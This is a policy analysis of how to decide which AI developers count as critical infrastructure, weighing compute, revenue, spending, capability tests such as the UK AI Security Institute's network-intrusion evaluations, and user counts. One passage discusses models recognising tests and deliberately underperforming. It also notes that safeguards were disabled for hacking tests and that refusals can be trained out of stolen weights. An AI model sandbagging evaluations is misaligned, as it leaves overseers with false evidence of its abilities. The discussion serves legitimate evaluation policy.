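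Far fewer models exceeded 10^26. Epoch AI was confident only about xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26. It estimated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but labelled the figure speculative, with a plausible range starting at half the threshold. It placed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 below the threshold and gave no estimate for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four companies would readily meet almost any other test of importance, but an official applying the American threshold to public evidence could have listed only xAI with confidence, would have had to guess about Anthropic, and would have lacked the estimates needed to decide on OpenAI and Google.

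Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) suggests that the number of models above fixed training-compute thresholds will rise quickly. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26, with a 90 per cent range of 45 to 148 for the higher threshold. The paper projects that the total computing available for AI will grow about fourfold a year and assumes that 30 to 40 per cent of it will go to training models for release. It divides that share among larger and smaller models in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023.

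Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) based its forecast on investment in the largest training run and reached similar results. It projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80 across its scenarios, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The start of 2027 is only weeks away, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's account of the 2026 statute, puts the current number at "a handful". Growth may have been slower than the median forecast, or the public count may lag because developers disclose little.

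Both forecasts count models, but a list of critical infrastructure would identify systems and their owners. Epoch AI's 33 models average nearly three per developer. At that ratio, 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 would come from about 30 developers, perhaps half of them American. This estimate is very rough because the ratio could easily change. Officials could manage to examine 15 American developers, but it is much more doubtful that the failure of all 15 would be catastrophic.

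The main reason for the rising count is that the line stays still. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a fixed threshold falls behind by a factor of ten in about 20 months. If the trend has continued since Grok-3 came out in February 2025, the largest run would now be close to 6 × 10^27 FLOP, and a model at the American line would have used less than a fiftieth of that. (A threshold that moves with the frontier would avoid this problem but create others.)

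### The case for compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. They argued that training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, that developers and regulators can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. But they recommended using it only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look.

The claim that compute can be measured early has held up best. A developer has to reserve chips for a large training run well in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before there is a model whose capabilities can be tested. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote to guide the state's legislation, lists this among compute's strengths, and SB 53 relies on it by covering developers that intend to cross the compute threshold. Early warning also helps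 guard against theft, because a thief can copy a model's weights long before the developer releases it.

The California Report suggests that the operators of computing facilities could check a developer's figures, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that existing regimes rely on what developers report and that none has an independent technical means of checking it. A company can't easily hide 100,000 chips, because they need a large building and a great deal of electricity, but it can more easily hide what they were used for. One training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP looks much the same from outside as three runs of 7 × 10^25 FLOP each, though only the single larger run crosses the American threshold.

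Correlation with capability is the most important of these claims, because without it a threshold would measure little besides electricity use. Epoch AI's estimates are good evidence for the correlation, since they infer training compute from test scores to within a factor of about two, which would be impossible if compute and capability were unrelated. But Epoch AI used the method only on models that were fairly efficient for their time. It declined to use it on "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because it thought the relationship might be different for them. This evidence therefore mostly doesn't cover the current generation of models.

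*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a compute threshold places a small and well-targeted burden on the industry, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. That was a fair description in 2025, but it becomes less accurate each year that the threshold stays at 10^26. If Epoch AI's median forecast is right, the threshold will cover more than a few companies by 2030.

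### The case against compute

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. She concluded that people who rely on compute thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Later developments have supported much of her argument.

Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability, partly because training methods improve. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that better data, optimisation and model architectures can all raise capability without any increase in compute. Regulators could instead count "effective compute", which adjusts for efficiency. If a new method needs half as many operations to reach the same ability, each operation counts double. This measure tracks capability more closely,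 but it loses much of the simplicity that made raw compute attractive. Anyone can multiply parameters by tokens, but experts could easily disagree about how efficient a secret training method is.

A developer can also reach frontier abilities while staying below a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four ways: fine-tuning a smaller trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when running the model. SB 53 partly addresses the first by adding the compute for fine-tuning to that of the original training run, but its wording is ambiguous about whether this applies when one company did the original run and another did the fine-tuning.

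The largest gap in these thresholds is compute at run time. According to *Beyond Training*, no existing regime attaches any obligation to it. A model uses about two operations per parameter to produce a token and about six to train on one, so its run-time compute matches its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Llama 3.1-405B would reach that point at about 47 trillion tokens. Reasoning models also do better on many tasks when they use more compute at run time, so two customers can get quite different abilities from the same weights.

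The problem became obvious soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that OpenAI's next leading model, o1, improved through reinforcement learning and thinking time rather than a much larger training run. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, and a few months later o3-mini matched o1 in both subjects. Epoch AI thinks the mini models probably used less than 10^25 FLOP, which would put them below both the European and American thresholds. Coding ability matters here because people who attack infrastructure need it.

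But this evidence weakens a test of models more than a test of developers. A company needs to cross the line only once to be listed as a developer. OpenAI, which made o3-mini, had also trained several much larger models, so the European threshold would still have covered it. The serious omission would be a developer that has trained only small models.

Reinforcement learning also makes the total harder to calculate. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that training after a model's initial run once took about 1 per cent of the compute, and that industry observers in 2025 put the share at 10 to 20 per cent and rising. Developers often generate the data for this stage with other models, and it is unclear whether the compute used to generate it should count. It is also unclear how to count compute when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, or when a model keeps learning after release. SB 53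 counts reinforcement learning but does not mention artificial data or failed runs. A company near the threshold could choose whichever reading put it on the side it preferred. This is a smaller problem for the leading companies, because one whose runs are 50 times larger than the threshold would exceed it under any of these readings.

Some models also exceed the threshold but have little to do with the risk. Three of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list generate video. If a foreign intelligence service stole one, the theft would be embarrassing and might help propagandists, but the model would be no use for breaking into a power grid. Kumar and Manning think it is unclear whether the EU's rules on general-purpose models cover video generators.

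*The California Report* concludes that regulators should not use training compute alone, and that it may work best as an easy initial screen for companies that need more scrutiny. *Beyond Training* reaches much the same view, which is also close to Heim and Koessler's. Serious supporters of compute thresholds don't propose relying on compute alone, so there is less disagreement than the debate suggests. A Section 9 list that used 10^26 FLOP as its only criterion would go further than they propose.

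### Revenue as a second condition

The state laws use revenue mainly to exempt smaller companies. According to the findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the aim is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, although these companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risks that need further legislation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the combination of developer and model thresholds in similar terms. The California Assembly reports that, while the bill was in progress, legislators limited the safety framework requirement to large frontier developers.

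Counting affiliates' revenue has one clear advantage over the "primary purpose" definition that Americans for Responsible Innovation propose for an AI sector. An advertising company with a leading AI model passes the revenue test without any debate about its purpose. But the test does not distinguish between kinds of revenue. If a supermarket group owned a small AI laboratory that had crossed the compute threshold, the group's grocery sales would make the laboratory "large". A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no product yet would not qualify, although its weights might be a much more attractive target for theft.

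The figure also lags because it covers the previous calendar year. A developer whose product suddenly succeeds in February can serve half the country's hospitals by autumn and still not count as a large developer until January. That delay may be acceptable for a duty to publish documents, but it is harder to justify for a list meant to help find dangerous weaknesses before an attacker does.

Officials can learn a little about reliance from revenue, but not from training compute, since customers rarely pay for a service they never use. But price and importance are only loosely connected. A county might pay a few thousand dollars a year for software that sorts emergency calls, while a film studio pays millions for special effects it could postpone. A developer that gives its model away may have many users and almost no revenue from them.

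### Spending on research as the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the main object of regulation. Their illustrative wording covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on relevant AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Relevant research means work to train models on extensive and diverse data with the express or foreseeable aim of letting them perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. They stress that the sum is only an example, and that a law could instead count spending on compute alone, or combine the two measures.

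One argument for regulating AI companies rather than individual models is that companies change more slowly. A legislator can follow which five or ten American firms are at the frontier without learning how a new training method works. Proponents compare AI with banking, where regulators oversee the institution because its products change quickly and a failure in its processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A pill that has left the factory, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later. A hosted model is more like a bank's product because the developer can alter it every week, and an intruder in the developer's systems might be able to as well.

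They also point to risks that no measurement of a model would reveal. A developer might fail to guard a secret method that would let a foreign government build powerful models of its own, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its internal systems. Dozens of small models working together may be as dangerous as a single large one, even if none of them crosses a threshold. These are good reasons for officials to look at a developer's security as a whole, but they apply less well to Section 9, which starts from infrastructure instead of companies. Still, officials could use a spending test to decide whose infrastructure to examine first.

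The most obvious objection is that a developer could evade the threshold by dividing its research among several legal entities, each spending $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, such as the common control tests in banking, and that a sham reorganisation would be conspicuous because so few firms are at the frontier. The California and New York laws support their reply, since both count affiliates, and the New York State Senate's text defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert.

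Even honest accounting could put two companies doing identical work on opposite sides of the $1 billion threshold. One developer may rent its chips and record the full cost as research, while another buys them and spreads the cost over several years. Private companies don't have to publish their research budgets, and outsiders can't see what anyone "plans to spend". The description of relevant research also depends on the developer's aim, and a company training a specialised model to control power plants could truthfully say its aim was narrow.

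A spending threshold also becomes outdated, though more slowly than a compute threshold. Epoch AI found that the cost of the hardware for the largest training run had been rising about threefold a year, while the compute in that run grew 4.6-fold a year because chips also improved. Hardware for one run is only part of a research budget, but the comparison supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that legislators would have to revise a spending threshold less often.

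Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about underinclusion than about evasion. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a test that covers only the biggest spenders will miss many of the developers that matter, and they say they have no very good answer to this. They recommend investing heavily in making infrastructure resistant to malicious use of AI, which would protect the power grid no matter whose model an attacker used. *The California Report*, published a few weeks before their paper, describes generic developer-level thresholds as undesirable in the current AI landscape.

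Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger measures research spending, but their comparison of a large developer to a large bank is based on reliance. They imagine a system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies use, and that handles billions of dollars of commerce every day. A company can spend $1 billion on research without a single customer. Spending and reliance may go together at today's largest developers, but the test would not detect a case where they didn't.

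### What size can show about criticality

A developer's size is most useful for judging how attractive a target it is for theft. Someone who copies the weights of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP avoids perhaps $140 million in computing costs, as well as the cost of the salaries and failed experiments that preceded the training run. A large research budget also suggests that the developer has valuable methods that are not in the weights. A ranking by compute or research spending is a reasonable starting point for identifying the companies a foreign intelligence service would most want to steal from, and officials can make one before the models are finished.

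Training compute is only a starting point because the benefit of stealing a model depends on what other models are available. A model's training compute is fixed, but the advantage of stealing it shrinks as other developers catch up, and disappears if someone publishes an equally good model. A model trained in early 2025 might still be above the American threshold in 2028, when hardly anyone would bother to steal it. The value of stolen weights also depends on the compute needed to run them. If a model needs thousands of chips running for hours to find a flaw in a utility's software, its weights are worth much more to a government with a large data centre than to a criminal gang.

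Training compute and research spending are almost useless for estimating the harm an outage would cause. Suppose two developers each train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and one sells it to hospitals while the other keeps it for internal experiments. A compute threshold would treat them alike, though only the first could endanger patients by going offline. Revenue might separate them, but it would not show whether the customers were hospitals or film studios, or how soon they could switch to another supplier. Tampering presents the same problem, since the damage also depends on who uses the model.

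An 80-person firm whose model sorts emergency calls would probably fall below the training compute, spending and revenue thresholds. It might have adapted a small model for a few thousand dollars, and its revenue could be under $20 million. Lowering the thresholds far enough to include it would also bring in thousands of companies whose failure would inconvenience only their customers, and officials would still have to find out who uses each model and for what.

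## Demonstrated capabilities

Under a capability test, a developer counts as critical infrastructure if it has a model that can do something dangerous, or something a rival government would badly want. The usual example is breaking into a defended network. The test doesn't depend on training costs or customers, so it can cover a small laboratory that falls below every size threshold but has an exceptional hacking model. It would still miss the 80-person firm whose model sorts emergency calls, because sorting calls isn't a dangerous ability.

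Judging developers by their models' demonstrated capabilities works best for assessing the risk of theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights also gets its capabilities. A model's score on hacking tests is almost no use for estimating the harm from an outage, since even the best hacking model may have no customers. The federal government already judges models by their capabilities, but not to decide what counts as critical infrastructure.

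### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, which means scoring the models on a fixed set of tasks. The departments also had to set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA's director and others.

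The order is unclear about what the NSA's director decides. Read literally, "such a determination" refers to the threshold, and the order doesn't specify who applies it to a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as having the director both set the threshold and apply it to particular models, which seems the natural way to run the process.

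Developers take part voluntarily in the framework that the order describes. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models, but this limits only the section itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

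The order labels models rather than companies. It doesn't designate any developer as critical infrastructure or mention the Section 9 list. Its examples of critical infrastructure operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and it directs DHS to help them get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order therefore treats developers as suppliers to critical infrastructure. Helping operators get these models could still make some developers more critical over time. If hundreds of utilities use one covered model to look for vulnerabilities in their software, anyone who secretly alters that model could make it miss important ones.

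A Section 9 listing requires a believable path to catastrophe, so having a covered model is not enough to put a developer on the list. The NSA uses its threshold to select models for an early look, and a low threshold makes sense because a wrong inclusion wastes only some testing time. The order also contains no procedure for removing the covered-model label once a model's abilities have become ordinary, while the Secretary must review the Section 9 list every year.

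### A framework nobody outside can read

The White House says it finalised the framework on 1 August, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for the advocacy group Protect Democracy. Officials described the framework only in general terms and did not disclose its contents, its legal basis or the companies taking part. Later that month the NSA's deputy director also declined to name the companies, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the NSA does get access to every model, outsiders will not be able to infer from a developer's participation how dangerous its models are.

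Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. In its complaint, the group calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

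The government provided an index of the records it withheld. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. The government claimed exemptions for that document covering classified material, information protected by other secrecy laws, and privileged internal discussion. Seven pages can hardly contain a full set of hacking tasks with scoring rules, so the document more likely sets out a procedure, which there is less reason to keep secret.

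It is also unclear how voluntary the system is in practice. In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare), Conner (2026) calls it de facto licensing and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several. VandeHei names neither the models nor the sources. If the account is accurate, officials may already have much of the evidence needed to rank developers by capability, but outsiders could not check the ranking.

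The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody is in a position to catch its mistakes. It wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partner" status, based on what an organisation does.

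Outside assessors would probably help with technical errors. They would be less useful against political pressure, because the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test top models for these dangers. If that is right, an assessor would need people as skilled as the NSA's to catch its errors.

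### A test on a hardened network

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has published a test comparable to the classified benchmark. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes how three OpenAI models tried to compromise the institute's hardest simulated network without human help.

Zero Energy imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, working with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In its earlier networks, the institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find. It left none in this one, so a model had to find a way through that the designers had not planned.

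GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The time in the headline is from the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

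Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) details several limits of these results. The institute turned off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automated defences but no security staff watching for intruders, so the test did not measure whether a model could avoid detection or cause lasting damage. Because of a setup error, the models started with more access to internal systems than the institute intended, roughly what an attacker with an existing foothold would have. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search.

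Turning off the safeguards in a test matters a great deal when assessing misuse by customers of the public service, who would face those safeguards. It matters much less for theft, because someone who holds the weights can usually train the refusals away and doesn't have to run the developer's filters. The safeguards-off result is therefore the right one for a Section 9 assessment of theft.

The lack of defenders is a more serious limit of the test. A large utility or bank has staff who watch its networks, and a break-in that takes 15 hours gives them some chance to notice. The test network also belonged to an imaginary research company rather than a power plant. The test makes it plausible that someone who stole these weights could compromise a well-protected office network after getting a foothold. Officials would need separate evidence that the thief could go from there to causing a regional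 blackout.

The number of runs also limits what officials can infer. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with any true success rate above about 74 per cent, which is precise enough for most purposes. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier network called The Last Ones, and the AI Security Institute reported that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. That result is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the law covered models that succeed more than half the time, those ten runs would not have shown whether it covered Mythos Preview.

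Such a rule would probably be a mistake, because an attacker can often try again. If each try has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five tries is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 per cent. A failed attempt may alert the target, but the attacker can then move on to another company.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI sets a "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach this threshold in two ways. It can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

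Because either route is enough, two evaluators can report different results without contradicting the rating. The British institute considers that its test supports the rating through the second route. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by another evaluator, Irregular, includes tasks about finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the highest level, "Elite". An official who had set the threshold at Elite challenges would therefore have classed neither model as dangerous.

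OpenAI has also acted before it was certain how capable a model was. On 7 August it announced that, based on early evaluations of the then-unreleased Astra, it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level. It tightened protection of the weights, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. GPT-6 Astra later became the first model OpenAI released with a Critical rating. Thesis9 reports that only a smaller group of approved security users can access a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer hacking requests.

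This rule is sensible for guarding against theft, which is irreversible, but it would be harder to use for a government list. Nobody can rule out dangerous abilities in a model that hasn't been tested properly, so officials who applied the rule literally would have to list every developer with a large untested model. They could apply it only to models with some evidence of dangerous abilities, as OpenAI in effect did with Astra.

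A developer's rating of its own models is useful evidence for officials, because the company knows its models best and has little commercial reason to exaggerate the danger to its own security, though it may have some reason to exaggerate how powerful they are. But the company sets its own threshold and can change it, and another developer may use a different threshold or none. If the government listed every company that announced a Critical model, it would include those that test carefully and publish what they find, but miss a rival that had never tested its equally dangerous model. Officials can use a company's rating to decide which developers to examine first, but they need to run the same tests on all of them.

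### Models with no public users

In August, when OpenAI tightened security around Astra, the public could not use the model. In December, Anthropic (2026) reported in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they are not publishing their methods.

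VandeHei gives a more alarming account of the same events. In it, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they had not broken encryption but could plausibly do so with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the research.

None of this depends on how many people use the models. A foreign intelligence service would want them just as much if the companies had never released a product. A capability test can identify a developer that has highly capable models but no released product, which a test based on users or revenue would miss.

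Thieves could steal mathematical findings as well as the weights. A finding may fit in a few pages, and an employee could memorise the main idea. The thief wouldn't need the chips to run a large model, though exploiting the finding may take a great deal of computing. An assessment that covered only the storage holding the weights would miss the researchers' notes and the logs of the model's output. Guarding the findings becomes less important as organisations move to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, but a power company with old equipment may take much longer.

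The cryptography case also shows how much depends on which abilities officials test. Breaking into Zero Energy and finding a flaw in the mathematics of encryption are different skills, and a model could be excellent at one and mediocre at the other. Executive Order 14409 covers "advanced cyber capabilities", which may or may not include this kind of pure mathematics. It doesn't cover biology, although OpenAI's own framework has levels for biological and chemical dangers and for AI that improves itself. A Section 9 list must be based on a cyber incident, but the theft of a model that could help design a pathogen would be a cyber incident with consequences outside computing, so officials would need tests for those abilities as well.

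Finding out about an unreleased model is difficult. The government's 30 days of access under the order come before a planned release to trusted partners. A developer that keeps a model for its own research has no such release date, and it may request an assessment during development but doesn't have to. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. A small laboratory with one remarkable model could easily leave a similar gap if it doesn't want to deal with the NSA.

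Even when officials know of the model, they may struggle to show that it is vital if nobody outside the laboratory uses it. The joint statement gives them a somewhat better argument. Anthropic and OpenAI say that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and the government referred to these discoveries in a public warning, so defenders may have begun to rely on unreleased models for such warnings. However, if someone stole a model, the defenders would still have their copy.

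The government can help protect such a model without designating its developer as critical infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president directed defence, energy and intelligence officials in a memorandum of 5 June to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. A developer worried about spies might get much of the help it needs through that work.

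### Why a failed test proves little

A model that breaks into a network in a fair test has the ability to do so, but one that fails doesn't necessarily lack it. The testers may have stopped too early, written poor instructions or given the model bad tools. The British institute notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting. It regards the whole result as "a floor, not a ceiling", which means the models that passed may also be able to do more than they showed.

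The number of tokens a model uses measurably affects its results, so the institute plots each model's progress on The Last Ones against tokens used, up to 100 million per attempt. A legal threshold would need to fix that number. Otherwise one team could place a model below the threshold after spending $50 per attempt, while another could place the same model above it after spending $5,000. A fixed budget makes the test fairer between developers, but a foreign government that has stolen the weights can spend as much as it likes.

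Results can also change between versions of a model that share a name. In the AI Security Institute's tests, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in its development) solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that difference alone could be luck, but the newer version also solved a second network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. An assessment of the earlier version would therefore have been out of date, even though the model's name on the list had not changed.

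A model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately hold back, so that its score understates what a thief could do with it. Testers can make the test more like real work, or read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back. OpenAI already monitors Astra's reasoning for risky behaviour during training and evaluation. Neither precaution is foolproof, and a model might hold back without writing down why. This problem is worse for tests of whether a model will behave well than for tests of what it can do, because a model can't fake the ability to break into a network. This is another reason for officials to treat a pass as strong evidence of a capability and a failure as weak evidence that the model lacks it.

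Benchmarks also saturate, which means the best models all get full marks and the test can no longer rank them. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking ability. Zero Energy saturated the first time it was used. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", according to Constantin. If every test takes five months to build and the next model passes it in a week, officials will much of the time have no test that can rank the leading developers.

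Saturation is less of a problem for a list than for a ranking, however, because a fixed test of real danger still identifies the dangerous models after several of them pass it. Time and cost can also distinguish models with perfect scores. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, needed well under half the time and money that GPT-6 Astra did. But scores can't show when enough developers have passed that a single theft would make little difference.

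### A secret threshold on a list that needs objective criteria

Section 9 requires "consistent, objective criteria" and lets a listed owner ask for reconsideration. A classified threshold could in principle be consistent and objective if the NSA gave every model the same tasks, budget and pass mark. But outsiders couldn't check that it did, so a developer that had quarrelled with the White House could reasonably wonder whether its model had faced a harder test than a friendlier company's.

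Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to seek reconsideration of its listing. Suppose the Secretary lists a developer because its model passed a classified test, and the developer believes that a setup error like the one in Zero Energy made the test too easy. To argue this, the developer needs to know how the testers set up the network and how much access they gave the model at the start. Executive Order 14409 lets the government share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company with cleared staff might see enough to object.

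The usual objection to publishing the threshold is that it would help adversaries, and this is plainly right for some of the information. If the tasks became public, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer reliably measure capability. Foreign intelligence services could use a public list of the models that passed to decide what to steal. The details of a test could also reveal which defences the NSA expects AI to defeat.

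But these arguments don't justify hiding the definition of a dangerous ability or the procedure for testing it. OpenAI has published its one-sentence definition of "Critical", and Britain's institute has published the general design of its test, the number of runs and the results for named models. The government could likewise publish its definition, the number of attempts and the budget for each attempt, while keeping the tasks and scores classified. A developer might then try to keep its model just below the threshold, but that would require giving up some real ability, which would be an acceptable result.

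Secrecy also creates a risk. The Congressional Research Service points out that gathering sensitive model details and cyber threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. If the NSA gets the access it wants to all models, a spy inside the government could learn which developer is most worth stealing from without breaking into any developer's systems.

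## Number of users

Under a test based on the number of users, a developer would count as critical infrastructure once enough people or businesses used its models, regardless of how capable those models were. The developers of the most widely used chatbots would easily qualify. For other developers, the result could depend on how officials define a user.

### What officials could count

The broadest count is registered users, which includes everyone who opened an account and never came back. Monthly active users are the people who used the service during a given month. Business customers are organisations of any size, so a hospital chain with 40,000 staff and a two-person design studio would each count as one. OpenAI's *1 million businesses putting AI to work*, from November 2025, counts every organisation that pays for business use through the workplace version of ChatGPT or OpenAI's developer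 platform.

Officials could also measure use of a developer's programming interface, which developers usually report in tokens. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's interface was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October, and OpenAI reported more than 15 billion a minute earlier in the year. These totals are a poor guide to importance, because an essential service may use few tokens. An emergency dispatch centre that sent a model 2,000 requests a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would use as many tokens in a day as Google's interface handles in about four milliseconds.

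Users who reach a model through another company's product are the hardest to count. If a bank builds its customer assistant on a developer's model, the developer sees one customer, the bank, and the people using the assistant may not know whose model it is.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a way to count many of these people. They define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. Every sizeable company that offers the model would report how many registered users sent it more than a minimum number of requests in a given month. It would do the same for internet addresses, to cover people without accounts, and for users of its programming interface. The regulator would then add up the reports for each model. People who use the bank's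 assistant would be counted in the bank's report, and people who use Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud platform would be counted in Amazon's. The total would count some people twice, but the researchers expect the effect to be negligible.

A developer's user count can depend heavily on how "user" is defined. For example, an invented developer, Larkfield, runs a chatbot in Europe, and its model also powers the assistant on another company's phones. That assistant has 40 million monthly users, 5 million of whom also use the chatbot. The two thresholds in the table come from European laws, although neither law applies its threshold to every count here.

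| What officials count | Larkfield's figure | Line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered users | 60 million | 45 million | Passes |
| Monthly active users of the chatbot | 30 million | 45 million | Fails |
| Monthly active users, including the phone assistant | 65 million | 45 million | Passes |
| Registered business customers | 12,000 | 10,000 | Passes |
| Business customers active that month | 7,000 | 10,000 | Fails |

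### Ten thousand business users in the EU AI Act

The threshold of 10,000 business users comes from Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, which lists criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk even if it falls below Article 51's compute threshold. The copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu has seven criteria, including the size of the training data and the model's benchmark results. The sixth is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The Act presumes a high impact once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The seventh is the number of registered end-users, for which the Annex gives no threshold.

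Passing 10,000 registered businesses settles only the question of market impact. The European Commission's *Recital 111* explains that the Commission must still make an overall assessment of the criteria before it designates a model. The wording refers to making a model available to registered businesses, so Larkfield's 5,000 inactive customers would seem to count.

The threshold is low for a large developer. OpenAI says that 2.5 million businesses use its products, and it would meet the threshold if 10,000 of them, or one in 250, were registered users in the Union. A developer that supplied its model to every national grid operator in Europe and no one else would have only a few dozen business users and fall far short.

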